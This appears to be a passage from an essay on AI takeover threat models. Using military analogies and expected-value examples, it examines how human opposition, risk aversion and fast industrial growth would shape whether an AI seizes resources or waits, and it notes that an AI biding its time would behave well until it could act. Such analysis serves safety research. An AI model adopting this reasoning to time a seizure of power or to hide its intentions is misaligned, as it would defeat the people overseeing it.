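Fast growth would also make hardware easier to hold. According to Forethought's interview, cheap, disposable infrastructure would suit a fast-growing economy. If an AI's industry doubled every year, the factories it had today would make up only about a thousandth of its capacity ten years later. The AI could guard many of them lightly and replace those it lost. Garrisons were such a burden for Napoleon partly because he could not replace his supply route whenever the enemy cut it. An AI would have the same problem with anything slow to rebuild, such as an advanced chip factory, so it would have to guard those sites much more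 heavily than the rest.

### Misjudging its own position

Generals advanced past the culminating point partly because their reports arrived late and success encouraged them to continue. An AI could count its chips and power stations almost instantly, and it might have no pride. It would therefore be less likely to overlook its shortages than Vatutin was in 1943.

An AI would find it much harder to work out what other people would do. Truman's advisers had good information about their own army in 1950 and still misjudged whether China would enter the Korean War. Even with more computing power, an AI could not find out whether governments would combine against it if they had not yet decided. It might also have no earlier case to learn from and only one chance. Benson-Tilsen and Soares leave this out by assuming that the agent always finds the best plan, though they say that practical systems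 would have to rely on approximations.

An AI that judged its limits more accurately might take more resources, because it could safely go closer to those limits, which would leave less for everyone else. The commander in the earlier example, whose estimate of his limit had a standard error of 100 km, did best to stop about 84 km short of that estimate. With a standard error of 20 km, he should stop only about 17 km short. He would be just as likely to go too far, but would overshoot by much less.

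### Whether opposition deters or delays

Human opposition may be the most important limit on an AI, because it can make every other part of acquiring resources harder. People own nearly all the power stations and chip factories, and they can refuse to supply, repair or connect them. If people would notice an AI seizing resources and could stop it in time, an AI trying to keep what it already had would do better to trade for them.

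The same calculation can favour waiting. Suppose an AI values complete success at 100, failure at 0, and living within its limits at 40. If an attempt now would succeed 30 per cent of the time, its expected value is only 30, so the AI should leave people alone. If the AI expects its chance of success to rise to 90 per cent in two years, it should still leave them alone now, but only because it would do better to act later, so opposition has only delayed the attempt.

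While the AI waits, people might discover its intentions and shut it down. In this example, that risk would have to exceed one in three each year for living within its limits to be the better choice. But an AI that expected a stronger rival AI to take everything next year would gain little from patience and might act despite poor odds, as the weak rulers do in the model of conquest among many kingdoms.

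Opposition deters the AI permanently only if the AI's chance of success never rises above 40 per cent. People can try to ensure this by improving their defences at least as fast as the AI grows stronger. They can also give the AI more to lose. If living within its limits were worth 95 to the AI, it would need a chance of success above 95 per cent.

An AI's attitude to risk has a similar effect. Thorstad mentions risk aversion and limits on how much an agent can value any outcome as possible restraints on harmful trade-offs. Suppose an AI has 16 per cent of all resources and could try to get the rest, but would lose everything if it failed. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it should try whenever its chance of success is above 16 per cent. If it values them by their square root, so that each addition matters less than the one before, it should try only when that chance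 is above 40 per cent. But no degree of risk aversion would restrain it if it became almost certain to win and still wanted more.

Human institutions may not keep up the opposition that deterrence requires. According to Forethought's interview, competition makes it hard for anyone to choose slow growth, because physical output is a source of military power and a country that holds back falls behind. Governments and firms could therefore choose to give an AI more chips, energy and robots because each fears the others. The AI would then become relatively stronger without having to seize resources, an act that might unite people against it.

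It would also be hard to tell whether an AI had been deterred from taking resources by force or was waiting for a better chance, because in both cases it would trade, keep its agreements and seize nothing. Years of good behaviour would be weak evidence about an AI that had never had a realistic chance of succeeding. Better evidence would come from tracking whether people could still stop it, and whether that was getting easier or harder.
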